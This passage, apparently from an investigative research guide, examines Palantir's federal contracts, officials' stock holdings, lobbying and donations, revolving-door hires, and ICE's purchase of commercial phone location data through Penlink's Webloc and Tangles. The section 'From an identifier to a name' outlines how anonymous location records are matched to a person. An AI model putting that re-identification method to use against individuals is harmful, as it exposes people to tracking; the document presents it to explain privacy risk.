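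| The Philadelphia Inquirer | About $60 million | April to September 2025 | ImmigrationOS only |

Migrant Insider's *ICE Contractors Reap Huge Profits From Unprecedented Funding Surge* puts ICE's spending on Palantir at $81.1 million for January 2025 to January 2026, up 297% on the previous period, which implies an earlier total of about $20.4 million. Both ImmigrationOS awards fall within the later period, and without them the total would be about $21 million. If Migrant Insider counted them in full, they account for almost the whole increase, and ICE's other spending on Palantir hardly changed.

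The start date probably explains why WIRED's total is lower than the obligations on a single order. ICE placed that order in September 2022, so WIRED's count would exclude any money ICE committed before the end of that year.

AFSC's total goes back to 2011, before the first ICM contract. The 2014 and 2019 awards and the 2022 order at its full potential value add up to about $250 million, so AFSC's $287 million is plausible if it added contract values and included earlier work. AFSC published its figure in March 2026, and adding the May order would bring it to about $373 million. Adding the $1 billion ceiling as well would be a mistake, because the May order already counts toward it.

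Researchers from Mijente, Just Futures Law and the Surveillance Resistance Lab, three groups critical of immigration surveillance, counted a still larger sum, $513 million in ICE and CBP awards to 11 firms in 2026, according to beSpacific's *Report sheds light on ICE’s booming arsenal of hi-tech surveillance tools*. Palantir and the defence company Anduril drove much of the growth, but the total covers all 11 firms. The report came out in June, so its 2026 figure cannot cover a full calendar year of actual awards.

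### Palantir's revenue and the Army's $10 billion

The sum in a contract is what a customer may spend, rather than revenue the company has earned. Palantir's 2025 revenue was $4.48 billion, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Palantir's *Form 10-K*, its annual report, attributes 54% of revenue to government customers, including governments outside the United States. That comes to about $2.4 billion.

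In the third quarter of 2026, Palantir earned $953 million from the US government, about 41% of its total revenue of $2.31 billion. *Palantir's US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina, 2026) takes both dollar figures from the company's earnings release. The 41% counts only the US government, while the 54% also includes foreign governments, so the difference between them doesn't show that government work fell as a share of the business.

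Palantir generally spreads the revenue from a contract evenly over its term. On that basis, ICE's $86.3 million order would bring in about $21.6 million a quarter, or 2.3% of the company's US government revenue in the third quarter. ICE is still a large customer by Palantir's standards. The $81.1 million reported by Migrant Insider is not far below the average of $93.9 million that Palantir earned from each of its top twenty customers in 2025, although Migrant Insider appears to count awards rather than revenue.

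The U.S. Army's agreement with Palantir replaces 75 separate contracts and has a ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years. The Army says this figure does not represent "any specific obligations or commitments". The Army and other parts of the Defense Department can use the agreement to buy Palantir's products, with discounts for larger volumes. The Army expects to avoid the fees that resellers added, which suggests that some of its earlier Palantir purchases are listed in the databases under resellers' names.

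Palantir treats such ceilings cautiously in its own accounts. At the end of 2025, it reported $4.4 billion in remaining value on its government contracts, assuming that customers take up every option and cancel nothing. It excluded another $12.3 billion in US government IDIQ contracts, which set terms without fixing how much the customer will buy, because their funding had not been determined or guaranteed. The Army agreement probably makes up most of that $12.3 billion.

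Even the $4.4 billion is uncertain, because many of Palantir's customers can end their contracts without showing that the company did anything wrong. US agencies also cannot take up an option more than a year in advance.

### Contract disclosure in Britain and Switzerland

In 2023, NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, chose a group led by Palantir to provide its Federated Data Platform, software that connects health data held in separate systems. The contract is worth up to £330 million over seven years, which is a limit on spending, like the Army's $10 billion.

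NHS England published the contract but redacted 417 of its 586 pages, or 71%. The published version confirms that the contract exists and who signed it, but many of the terms remain unknown. Researchers can check actual spending in NHS England's published lists of payments over £25,000. US agencies rarely publish the contract itself, and researchers there more often have the dates and amounts of every modification instead.

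Contract databases record only successful sales. The Swiss magazine Republik used information requests to investigate Palantir's unsuccessful efforts to win over the Swiss government. It reported repeated approaches to federal bodies over several years, most of which would not appear in procurement data.

Palantir disputed Republik's reporting and sued for a right of reply, but lost on 22 of 23 counts. Under Swiss law, a right of reply lets someone publish their own version of facts that the media have reported about them, and a court can rule on it without deciding whose version is true. So the ruling doesn't confirm every detail in Republik's articles, and Palantir's success on one count doesn't show that Republik made an error. The documents that the Swiss authorities released are better evidence of whether the articles are accurate.

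### Checking a headline figure

- **What does the sum measure?** "Up to" usually means a ceiling. Spending data should give the obligation, and sometimes the payments.
- **What dates does it cover?** A running total can change with the next modification, and a total that starts in 2011 is not comparable with one that starts in 2023.
- **Which buyers and sellers does it include?** A DHS agreement is not all ICE money, and a total for "surveillance firms" is not a total for Palantir.
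- **Does it count anything twice?** Orders fall under the ceiling of their parent agreement, and modifications are already in an order's current value.
- **Could other purchases be missing?** Resellers, subcontracts, reporting delays and classified work can all make a total too low.
- **Is there an award number?** Without one, or a document that identifies the contract, the figure is an assertion until someone traces it.

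## Checking officials' holdings, hiring and lobbying

Contract records show what an agency bought, but they rarely show who argued for the purchase or whether that person had ties to the seller. To find that out, researchers need officials' financial disclosures and ethics agreements, legislators' trade reports, lobbying and campaign-finance filings, and evidence of job changes. Most of these appear weeks or months after the events they record.

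### Officials' shareholdings

Senior officials in the US executive branch disclose their finances on a public form, OGE Form 278e. Nominees to posts that need Senate approval file it within five days of nomination, according to the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Types of Reports and Filing Deadlines*. Under the office's *Public Financial Disclosure* guidance, other new officials file within 30 days of taking office and include the assets of a spouse or dependent child.

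The form gives each asset's value as a range, such as $100,001 to $250,000, without the number of shares. A new official's report also leaves out past trades, so it doesn't show when someone bought a stake. If an official owns Palantir shares through an index fund, only the fund's name appears.

A range can also be a poor guide to how much an official stands to gain. According to an August letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), the Pentagon official Emil Michael held a stake of $500,000 to $1 million in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and later sold it at a $24 million profit. Warren's office objects that the Pentagon gave xAI a contract while Michael held the stake. The letter does not show what part, if any, he played in choosing the company, and it includes no reply from him.

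The best-known Palantir holding belonged to the family of Stephen Miller, President Trump's deputy chief of staff and homeland security adviser. Miller's *Public Financial Disclosure Report* (2025) lists $100,001 to $250,000 of Palantir shares in a child's brokerage account. Miller took office on 20 January 2025 and signed the report on 14 March, after a 30-day extension. A White House ethics official certified it on 6 June.

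The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a US watchdog group, then publicized the holding in *Stephen Miller's Financial Stake in ICE Contractor Palantir* (2025). POGO also checked Miller's disclosure from January 2021, which lists no Palantir shares, so the family probably bought them between Trump's two terms. The criminal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from taking part in a "particular matter", such as a contract, that affects their financial interests, and it treats a minor child's shares as the official's own.

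The law exempts small holdings. POGO found 11 other White House staff who had owned Palantir shares, and ten of them had no more than $15,000, which is within the exemption. The eleventh, Miller's policy adviser Kara Frederick, had between $50,001 and $100,000.

Miller's *Periodic Transaction Report* (2025) lists a sale of Palantir shares on 14 August 2025, in the same value range as the original holding. Officials must report a trade within 30 days of learning of it and no more than 45 days after it takes place. Miller signed the report 15 days after the sale. The White House's file name gives the year as 2026 instead of 2025, so a search by date could miss the report.

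Matching ranges don't prove that the family sold every share, but White House spokesperson Abigail Jackson told the news site NOTUS that Miller had divested "early in the administration" on official ethics advice. "There are no conflicts," she said. His next annual disclosure should show whether any Palantir shares remain.

### Recusals, ethics agreements and waivers

An official with a conflict of interest can sell the asset, stay out of the matter, or get permission to take part. Nominees to Senate-confirmed posts usually set out their plans in an ethics agreement, which the Office of Government Ethics can publish. According to POGO, two senior DHS officials, Troy Edgar and Robert Law, agreed to sell their Palantir shares. Miller's post doesn't need Senate approval, so there may be no agreement to look up.

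A waiver lets an official work on a matter despite a financial interest in it. An agency can also authorise an official to take part despite a personal or business relationship that might make the official look biased. Anyone who finds that an official with a conflict attended a meeting should therefore look for a waiver or authorisation before calling the attendance a violation.

*Screening Arrangement*, an undated memo from the Pentagon official Justin Mikolay, is a good example of a documented recusal. It asked the chief of staff to intercept anything about Palantir and give it to another senior official without telling Mikolay. The chief of staff could still let him take part by authorising it in writing or requesting a waiver. The memo shows that a procedure existed, but confirming that staff followed it would require a log of the intercepted matters.

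The evidence for Miller's recusal is weaker because it is a statement from an unnamed White House official, who told POGO that Miller had confirmed to ethics officials that he "has and will continue to recuse" from matters that could affect his shares. A memo like Mikolay's could document the recusal.

### Legislators' trades

Members of Congress must report trades within the same 30-day and 45-day limits, and their reports go online (Congressional Research Service, 2013). These reports also give values in ranges.

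Representative James Comer, a Republican who chaired the House oversight committee, bought between $1,001 and $15,000 worth of Palantir shares the day after Trump's inauguration in 2025. POGO points out that Comer, as chair, could have compelled the company to produce records. The purchase doesn't show that owning the shares affected any decision about an investigation.

Democrats have owned Palantir shares too. Representative Tom Suozzi first bought some in 2023, and NOTUS's *Democratic Rep. Tom Suozzi Dumps Palantir Stock* valued his holding at between $27,500 and $91,600. A later NOTUS story valued his sale at $15,001 to $50,000. Because the ranges overlap, readers can't tell from them whether he sold everything, but his office confirmed that he had sold the stock.

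### Lobbying on both sides

Companies that lobby Congress or federal agencies, and the outside firms they hire, file quarterly reports with Congress. The reports list spending, subjects, the lobbyists' names, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't identify the officials the lobbyists met or record what anyone said.

Palantir spent just over $1 million on federal lobbying in 2016 and close to $5.8 million in 2024, according to the Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation*. It spent nearly $2.6 million in the last quarter of 2023, more than the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. In 2025 it spent more than $6 million, according to NOTUS. A company's reported spending should already include its payments to outside firms, so adding those firms' reports would count some money twice.

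After Trump's election in 2024, Palantir hired a lobbying firm with connections to him. *Palantir Goes on a Democratic Lobbyist Hiring Spree* (Shaw, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company hired several lobbyists with Democratic backgrounds, including the former chief of staff to Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Another was Mark Begich, a former Democratic senator. His registration covers defence and science and technology but lists no specific bill or issue, according to Legis1, which tracks such filings. The quarterly reports that follow a registration may give more detail.

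Cristina Antelo, a Democratic lobbyist who began working for Palantir in 2026, told NOTUS that "the narrative about Palantir in Washington is not accurate". She said her firm wanted to give members of Congress, especially Democrats, more information and context. Palantir did not immediately respond to NOTUS.

### Whose donation is it?

Political committees report donations to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes them. The committees must also disclose larger sums that lobbyists have bundled, or collected from other people and delivered together.

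In January 2026, more than a dozen lobbyists at firms representing Palantir bundled $2.9 million for the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee, the campaign arm of House Democrats. Shaw (2026) reports in *DCCC Rakes in Millions From Palantir Lobbyists* that this was 38% of the committee's contributions for the month, which implies a total of about $7.6 million. Lobbyists at Invariant raised more than $1.8 million, and those at Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck raised $1.1 million, including money from the firm's own political committee.

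It would be wrong to write that Palantir gave House Democrats $2.9 million, because bundled money can come from any of Invariant's clients, which include Musk's SpaceX, or from the lobbyists' other contacts. Palantir paid Invariant $560,000 in all of 2025, less than a third of what Invariant's lobbyists raised in that one month. Some of the donors may work for Palantir, which readers can check in the committee's itemised list of donors.

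Companies that employ lobbyists also report certain political payments twice a year. For the second half of 2025, Palantir reported that its employees' political action committee gave $20,000 to support Republicans and $1,000 to support a Democrat. The company itself gave $50,000 to the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation.

The report does not list a gift to the new White House ballroom, although House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2025) name Palantir as a donor. This omission doesn't mean Palantir broke a rule, because the report covers only certain kinds of payment, and the gift may have been of another kind or made in another period.

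Executives' personal donations are a separate matter. POGO reports that Alex Karp gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, the same amount he reportedly gave to MAGA Inc. The reports may describe the same money, so anyone adding up Karp's donations should find both filings first.

An anonymous online database called "Palantir Payroll" lists nearly $7 million in donations to politicians including Trump and Kamala Harris, according to the Jersey Vindicator. Make the Road, an activist group that had publicised the database, later said the group had not created it. The database could still provide leads, but researchers need to confirm each donation in FEC records.

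### People who change jobs

The United States has no single public register of moves between government and private companies. Researchers have to trace them through staff biographies, LinkedIn profiles, company announcements and, for senior officials, the former employers listed in financial disclosures.

The Tech Transparency Project, a US group that investigates technology companies, looked for people who had moved between Palantir and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which oversees the military's adoption of AI. In February 2025, it identified six. Three had gone to Palantir from that office or related roles, including Greg Little, one of the first officials to run the office. The other three had worked at Palantir first. One of them, Will Thibeau, said he had been a contractor at the Pentagon office, not an employee, so job titles on profiles need checking.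 Palantir did not respond to the group's request for comment.

The same investigation found people from both parties at Palantir. Wendy Anderson held senior Pentagon posts under Obama, and Matthew Turpin worked on China policy in Trump's first White House.

Mike Gallagher, a Republican who had chaired the House select committee on China, left Congress in April 2024 and started at Palantir in June, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir taps former GOP Rep. Mike Gallagher as new defense business head* (2024). Palantir did not confirm the hire until 22 August, according to Axios' *Palantir hires China hawk Mike Gallagher* (2024). It said his expertise in national security and technology would advance its work, according to Defense Daily's *Palantir Hires Former Rep. Mike Gallagher For Defense Business*.

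Jon Tester, a former Democratic senator from Montana, confirmed in November 2026 that he had taken an advisory role with Palantir, after NPR broke the news in Garrett's *Palantir hires a former Democratic senator as it faces scrutiny* (2026). *Former U.S. Sen. Jon Tester takes advisory role with Palantir* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that Tester described the job as consulting and declined to give his pay. He said he saw "an opportunity to set the record straight on them" and had found most people at the company to be "very much about people's privacy". An adviser who doesn't lobby need not appear in the lobbying register, so news reports may be the only public record of such a job.

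Greg Barbaccia spent about a decade at Palantir before becoming the federal government's chief information officer in January 2025. In July 2026 a White House official confirmed that he would return to the company after leaving government at the end of August, according to Alder's *Outgoing federal CIO Greg Barbaccia will return to Palantir*. Barbaccia had not mentioned where he was going in his resignation email. Another official, Edward Forst, revealed the move when he told a graduation ceremony that "Palantir gets you back", a remark quoted by MeriTalk.

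Senior officials who negotiate for a private job must notify their ethics office. Barbaccia's notice, if he filed one, would show when the talks began, and any recusal filed with it would show which matters he gave up. Those documents would be more useful than the announcement because a prospective employer can create a conflict of interest before an official leaves.

The U.S. Tech Force, a federal programme, plans to hire 1,000 engineers and specialists to improve the government's AI infrastructure, in collaboration with Palantir and other companies. After two years, members can apply for full-time jobs at those companies, which have committed to considering them, according to Fortune (2026).

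The delays differ between records:

| Event | Date | What came later | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miller takes office | 20 January 2025 | Ethics official certifies disclosure on 6 June | 137 days |
| Miller sells Palantir shares | 14 August 2025 | Office of Government Ethics certifies report on 25 November | 103 days |
| Palantir's committee makes its first listed donations | 4 September 2025 | Palantir files its half-yearly report on 27 January 2026 | 145 days |
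| Gallagher starts at Palantir | June 2024 | Company confirms the hire on 22 August | About two months |

### The request to the inspectors general

On 8 December 2025, Senator Warren, Representative Jamie Raskin and seven other Democrats asked the inspectors general of DHS and the Defense Department to investigate contractors' ties to Trump officials. The lawmakers were concerned that some companies were "potentially receiving lucrative, no-bid contracts" because of those ties. Inspectors general investigate their own agencies and can obtain records the public can't.

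The letter covers several companies, including private prison operators. On Palantir, it mentions Barbaccia's former job, the shares owned by Miller and Frederick, and donations from the company and its executives. The lawmakers ask whether these officials took part in decisions about Palantir's contracts, and whether any officials had recused themselves or received waivers. They write that it is "unclear" whether Barbaccia had a role in the ImmigrationOS award, so they do not claim that he did.

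They also write that Miller "holds" Palantir shares, nearly four months after his reported sale. The Office of Government Ethics had certified his report of the sale 13 days before the letter, but the report may not have been public yet. Anyone who repeats the letter's claim now should also mention the sale.

Neither inspector general appears to have published a result, and the lack of one is not evidence for or against Palantir. In the August 2026 letter about xAI and other companies, lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general for a further review of awards to companies with ties to the Trump family. They complained that the Pentagon and the White House had repeatedly failed to explain how they made such awards.

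### From a tie to influence

A shareholding can give someone a motive, and a former job can give them contacts. Either tie amounts to influence only if it changed a decision, meaning that without it the agency would have chosen another company, paid less or held a competition.

The most direct evidence would be a record showing that an official with a conflict of interest took part. Don Fox, a former acting head of the Office of Government Ethics, gave POGO a hypothetical example in which Miller, knowing that Palantir would benefit, attends a meeting where DHS officials discuss improving their data analysis. No public record described here shows Miller, Frederick or Barbaccia taking part in a Palantir award, but calendars, emails and contract files could show whether they did. The Freedom of Information Act covers DHS and the budget office where Barbaccia worked, but not the White House Office,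 where Miller works.

Timing is weaker evidence. ICE ordered the ImmigrationOS prototype in April 2025, while Miller's family still owned Palantir shares. But ICE made a similar award in September, six weeks after the family sold the shares. Even if the shares explain the first award, the second would need another explanation, such as ICE's dependence on the prototype.

The possible gain from one award was also small. The April award of about $30 million equals roughly 0.7% of Palantir's 2025 revenue. If the share price had risen in proportion, a $250,000 holding would have gained less than $1,700. The conflict-of-interest law can still apply to a small gain, and a wider deportation policy could be worth far more to Palantir than one award.

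A no-bid award is more suspicious if the agency gives no reason for it. ICE gave reasons for both ImmigrationOS awards, but Tang noted that it gave none for choosing Palantir for the visa-screening system. In August 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed up to $243.9 million to Palantir's software in a memo that cites none of the legal grounds for avoiding competition, according to Defense One's *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work* (2026). The memo's subject line was "Funding Palantir", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pentagon memo directs $244m to Palantir with no competition*.

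The memo doesn't identify a contract, so justifications may follow when the Pentagon places orders. The Pentagon said it had issued similar memos about other companies, which makes special treatment of Palantir less likely. Defense One doesn't report any personal tie between Feinberg and Palantir.

Contracts won in competition are evidence against a general claim of favouritism. Palantir has received $3.2 billion in federal obligations since 2024, about half of it without competition. Agencies classed a substantial amount as competitive, but that label may describe only the parent contract, as with the DHS agreement.

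Earlier contracts also weaken the case. DHS spokesperson Tricia McLaughlin called POGO's questions "very silly" and said Palantir had held federal contracts for more than 14 years. Palantir has also pointed to its work with ICE under earlier presidents. This history is a good answer to a claim that Trump's officials brought Palantir into ICE, but a less convincing answer to questions about growth since January 2025, because a long relationship doesn't explain why the agency expanded it when it did.

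POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* uses records to show retired generals and defence officials helping another company, Rhombus, to sell its AI tools to the military. Such records are stronger evidence than a shareholding or a job history, because they document what people did to promote a sale. A shareholding or a job history is only a reason to look for those records. Palantir's ties are documented, but the claim that they won it a particular contract is still an inference.

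## Following bought data from a phone to an agency

Bought data is harder to trace than contracts, donations and job changes, which someone in or near government has to report. It passes through several private companies before an agency sees it, and few of them have to publish what they sell or to whom. Location data usually comes from an app on someone's phone. Other companies collect and resell it until one puts it into a search tool that an agency pays to use.

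### How location data leaves a phone

Christl and colleagues describe two main ways data leaves a phone. One is through code inside an app. Developers often add another company's ready-made software, called a software development kit (SDK), to show advertisements or study their users, and some add one just to sell data. An SDK may be able to read anything the app can, including the phone's GPS position and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. One company that sold data to the US military through another firm claimed to collect it from 40 million phones through 400 apps, including apps for Muslim prayer and family safety.

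The other way is through the auctions that sell advertising space. When someone opens an app that shows advertisements, an auction lasting less than a second decides which advertisement appears. To let advertisers decide what to bid, the auction system sends data about the user to dozens or hundreds of companies. This happens a few hundred times a day for the average European. A surveillance vendor can take part in the auctions or buy the data from a broker.

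Both routes produce similar records, with a time, an advertising ID and often a location. The advertising ID is a code that the phone's operating system provides so that advertisers can recognise the phone in different apps. A company that receives one record from a game and another from a weather app can use the ID to tell that both came from the same phone, although the ID contains no name.

Apple now requires apps to ask permission before they track people, which has reduced the supply of precise location data. Collectors therefore concentrate on apps that need a location to work, such as weather, navigation, fitness and dating apps. Without GPS, they can still estimate a phone's city from its internet address.

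An app's privacy policy is the first record to check, but most don't list the app's SDKs. Researchers can find out more by running the app and recording where it sends data. This shows which company receives the data first, but not which companies buy it later.

### Broker registers and regulators

An aggregator combines data from many apps or auctions, and a data broker resells it. One company often does both. California requires brokers to register with the state each year. The law defines a broker as a company that knowingly collects and sells data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, which excludes an app that sells only its own users' data.

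The register shows which brokers collect precise locations. In 2025, about 16% of the 522 registered brokers, or roughly 84 companies, said they did. Since 2026, brokers have also had to disclose whether they sell data to or share it with law enforcement, state governments or the federal government. This is probably the register's most useful field for finding a tie to an agency. Penlink says it has registered as a broker in several jurisdictions. If California is one of them, Penlink's 2026 entry should show whether it sells or shares data in this way.

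However, many brokers don't follow California's rules. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, checked the websites of all 522 brokers before and after a July 2025 deadline for publishing how many privacy requests they had received. Forty-five days after the deadline, only 9.2% had published everything the law requires, and 45% had published no figures.

The researchers also tested the request processes of 250 brokers. They chose 50 at random from those that had published no figures and 50 from each of four groups sorted by number of requests, then weighted the results to represent all 522. They found that 43% of brokers didn't let people exercise all six of their privacy rights, and 64% made requests harder than necessary; one required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row.

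About 20% asked for sensitive or hard-to-find details, such as a Social Security number or the phone's advertising ID. A location broker may have a good reason to ask for the advertising ID, since its records may not include names, but most people don't know where to find it.

The 9.2% figure is strict because a broker fails if it leaves out any of five request counts. About 53% published the number of deletion requests. The study measured how brokers handle privacy requests and didn't test whether they had obtained location data lawfully. In the register's own request figures, the state filled in missing answers with zeros, so a zero may mean that a broker received no requests or didn't answer.

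Californians can use a state website to ask all data brokers at once to delete their data. Brokers have had to process these requests since August 2026, and independent audits of the brokers begin in 2028.

Complaints and orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, can reveal more than a register because the FTC can demand a company's internal documents. It has brought cases against the location brokers X-Mode, Mobilewalla and Venntel. CBP and ICE both bought data from Venntel. According to a March letter from the Office of Senator Wyden (2026), the FTC finalised an order against Venntel in January 2025 after determining that the company had sold location data collected without people's consent.

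In the letter, 72 members of Congress argue that any broker still selling such data to the government is breaking the law against unfair business practices. This is their reading of the three cases, which all ended in settlements, so no court tested the FTC's position. The Venntel order also restricts data about sensitive places, such as clinics and places of worship, with exceptions for national security and some federal law enforcement work.

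### What Webloc and Tangles do

Most public information about Webloc comes from sales and contract documents. The most detailed is a reseller's 2021 proposal to El Salvador's police. Christl and colleagues have high confidence that it is authentic, and a 2025 Penlink document confirms the basic functions.

An analyst can start by drawing a boundary on a map and searching for phones that were inside it during a certain period. Adding a second area narrows the list to phones that visited both. The analyst can then select one phone, see where it has been, and set an alert for when it appears somewhere new. The data updates every 4 to 24 hours. One example in the proposal shows a man in Abu Dhabi whose phone had 141 apps. Over five days, the system located him 81 times by GPS and 110 times from nearby Wi-Fi.

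The 2021 documents also list age, gender, interests and whether someone is a parent. Penlink told the Citizen Lab that Webloc contains only location data tied to device identifiers. The Citizen Lab couldn't verify this, but the product may have changed since 2021.

Christl and colleagues also couldn't establish where Webloc's data comes from. The 2021 documents show Wi-Fi names, which advertising auctions don't carry, so at least some of the data probably came from SDKs then. The sources have almost certainly changed since. Public records document an agency's contract with Penlink, but none connects a particular app to Webloc.

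Analysts usually search Tangles by person instead of place, entering a name, phone number, email address or username. Tangles then finds matching social media accounts and analyses their posts and contacts. It also has facial recognition. Christl and colleagues cite an internal DHS report, which Senator Ron Wyden published, as evidence that the department used Tangles in 2020 to build files on people at Black Lives Matter protests in Portland.

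Anomaly Six, a Virginia company that two former military intelligence officers founded in 2018, sells similar location data to the US government. It has said that it draws on more than 500 apps, some of which contain its own SDK. In one presentation, it claimed it could track 3 billion phones in real time. The press reported in 2022 that it had demonstrated its tracking to a potential partner, Zignal Labs, on phones it said belonged to CIA and NSA staff.

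The demonstration suggests that Anomaly Six had data on some phones whose owners had strong reasons to avoid tracking. It doesn't verify the figure of 3 billion, which is six times what Webloc's reseller claimed. The reseller counted phones that appeared at least once a month, and Anomaly Six may have counted differently. To test either claim, an outsider would need to look up a random sample of phones and see how many appeared, how often and how accurately.

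### From an identifier to a name

The following records are invented, but they contain the kind of data that Webloc displays. They all have the same advertising ID.

| Day and time | Location |
|---|---|
| Monday, 23:40 | Apartment building on Mill Street |
| Tuesday, 03:15 | Apartment building on Mill Street |
| Tuesday, 10:20 | Accountants' office on Station Road |
| Wednesday, 02:05 | Apartment building on Mill Street |
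| Wednesday, 15:30 | Accountants' office on Station Road |

The phone's owner probably lives on Mill Street and works on Station Road. Suppose 60 working adults live in the Mill Street building, 200 people work in the Station Road office, and the city has 500,000 workers. If people's homes had nothing to do with where they worked, the expected number of residents who also worked in that office would be 60 × 200 ÷ 500,000, or 0.024. People often choose homes near their jobs, and couples sometimes work together, so the true number would be higher, but it would usually still be small enough to single out one person.

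To get a name, an analyst can buy a list of the building's residents from a data broker and compare it with the accountants' staff page. If one name appears on both, the phone is probably that person's. Some companies make these steps unnecessary by selling lists that match advertising IDs to names, email addresses and phone numbers.

Webloc can show on a map where a phone usually is by day and by night. The El Salvador proposal says an analyst can safely infer a person's home and workplace from such a map, and suggests sending officers to places linked to a suspect.

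Police in Tucson, Arizona, described a similar process in an internal report. They searched for phones that had been near a series of thefts and burglaries, and followed one to an apartment where it went after each crime. This helped them identify the suspect's workplace and a former girlfriend. The department had bought the tools for sex trafficking investigations, but one of these cases involved a few thousand dollars' worth of stolen cigarettes.

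The sheriff of Goliad County, Texas, told the Texas Observer about a search for the driver of a vehicle suspected of carrying undocumented immigrants. An analyst used Webloc to look for phones that had been at both an immigration checkpoint and a store named on a receipt, and found six. The sheriff didn't say whether any of them led to an arrest, and at least five may have belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case.

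Much advertising location data is inaccurate. Errors matter more when an agency starts its search with a place than when it already has a suspect's advertising ID. In a search by place, an error can add an innocent person's phone to the list of phones found there or leave out the right one. If the agency has the ID, a few correct points may be enough to find the person.

### ICE's no-bid purchase

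In September 2025 ICE gave Penlink a one-year order without competition. The order's value rose from $1,972,250 to $2,284,750 by December, according to HigherGov (2025). The order's public description mentions "cobweb and tangles licenses" but not Webloc, so someone who searched spending data for "Webloc" would miss the order. Christl and colleagues found Webloc in a separate contract document on SAM.

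ICE chose Penlink over competitors because it wanted one product that could search both phone locations and social media, according to ICE documents described in 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations*. Its reasoning for Palantir's case management software was similar.

The contract document assigns the tools to the intelligence office of Homeland Security Investigations, ICE's criminal investigations branch, for work on cross-border crime. It doesn't show how many searches staff have run or whom they have looked for. Usage figures exist for some other customers. The Los Angeles police ran 136 searches in 2022 and 1,319 in 2023, counting Tangles and Webloc together.

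ICE's order ended on 24 September 2026. ICE had forecast a follow-on purchase of $10 million to $20 million (HigherGov, *PenLink*), but a forecast doesn't commit an agency to buy anything. In October, ICE announced plans for another no-bid contract with Penlink, for a system that would let agents use an AI assistant to search wiretaps, call records and live phone locations. Wriston and Barragán (2026) point out in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* that the notice doesn't specify whether the system will include Webloc data. The statement of work may specify this, if ICE releases it.

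### What the inspector general found in 2023

ICE had bought location data before. In September 2023 the DHS inspector general reported on purchases by ICE, CBP and the Secret Service. The office identified nine contracts for access to two databases in fiscal years 2019 and 2020, according to FedScoop's *ICE pursuing privacy approvals related to controversial phone location data*. Staff at the three agencies ran at least 71,000 searches in those years, according to *DHS Disregards Internal Policies and Avoids Fourth Amendment Protections* (Villegas Bravo, 2024).

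Federal law requires agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they start collecting identifiable information with new technology. The assessment describes what an agency collects, why, and who receives it. None of the three agencies had an approved assessment when they used the data. ICE argued that the data was anonymous, so its purchase requests went to the buying office without a privacy officer's review. But the inspector general found that ICE and CBP had used the data to link phones to people.

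Staff also shared accounts and passwords, and one CBP employee used the data to track coworkers. The vendors logged searches, but none of the supervisors interviewed mentioned checking the logs. One Secret Service official didn't know the logs existed three years after the agency began using the data.

The March 2026 letter from Congress describes these findings as violations of federal law through "warrantless purchase and use". The violation the inspector general established was the missing privacy assessments. DHS redacted much of the section on how the agencies used the data, and Villegas Bravo couldn't tell whether it discussed warrants. The report therefore supports the claim that the agencies broke privacy rules, but not that the inspector general found the purchases unconstitutional.

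CBP (2024) published an assessment covering December 2018 to September 2023 only after it had stopped using the data. ICE at first refused to stop using the data while it lacked an approved assessment, but later said it had stopped in late 2023. ICE reversed that decision with its 2025 order.

The inspector general also recommended a department-wide policy on buying and using location data. *DHS telemetry audit and the policy recommendation that remains open* (2026) reports that the recommendation was still open on 9 September 2026, but notes that this doesn't prove DHS has done no work on a policy. To check ICE's current use, a researcher can look for an approved privacy assessment that covers Webloc, then ask ICE for its search logs or any audits of them.

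Lawmakers have also tried to get such information. In February 2026, 13 House Democrats asked DHS for its legal justification, its rules for storing the data, and its process for catching abuse, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats question DHS, ICE use of surveillance tech*. ICE had agreed to brief Senator Wyden's office on 10 February but cancelled the day before without explanation.

In the March letter, the lawmakers asked the inspector general to investigate again. They wanted to know whether DHS agencies were buying illegally obtained data, whether the agencies had used it on people protesting against or monitoring ICE, whether anyone was auditing searches, and why DHS still had no department-wide policy. In February, the inspector general had opened a broader audit of how DHS handles personal data. As of September, public records didn't show whether a second investigation of location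 data had begun.

### Does an agency need a warrant to buy the data?

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches, and police generally need a judge's warrant before a search. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the Supreme Court ruled that police had conducted a search when they attached a GPS device to a car and tracked it for 28 days. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled that obtaining seven days of location records from a phone company was also a search. Neither case involved data that the government had bought.

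ICE's lawyers have concluded that staff can query commercial location data without a warrant, according to an internal analysis shared with 404 Media and described in beSpacific's *Inside ICE’s Tool to Monitor Phones in Entire Neighborhoods*. The usual argument is that *Carpenter* concerned records the government forced a company to hand over, and the Court called its decision narrow. A broker sells its data voluntarily, and private customers can buy it too. Phone users can also refuse to give an app their location, whereas a phone can't make calls without connecting to a tower. Agencies add that the data has no names attached.

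Villegas Bravo argues that this defeats the purpose of *Carpenter*. App data can be more precise than phone company records, so an agency that buys it may learn more than it would have with a warrant. People who let a weather app use their location don't expect the police to receive it. Leaving out names also does little to protect people when an analyst can work out someone's home and workplace from a few location points.

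Agencies are right that *Carpenter* doesn't directly cover purchases. Their claim that the data is anonymous is much weaker, because Webloc's sales material describes how to identify people. The main legal question is whether the Constitution protects the record of someone's movements itself or only limits how the government can obtain it. The FTC's cases weaken the claim that people consented, but a broker's violation of consumer law doesn't automatically make an agency's purchase an unconstitutional search.

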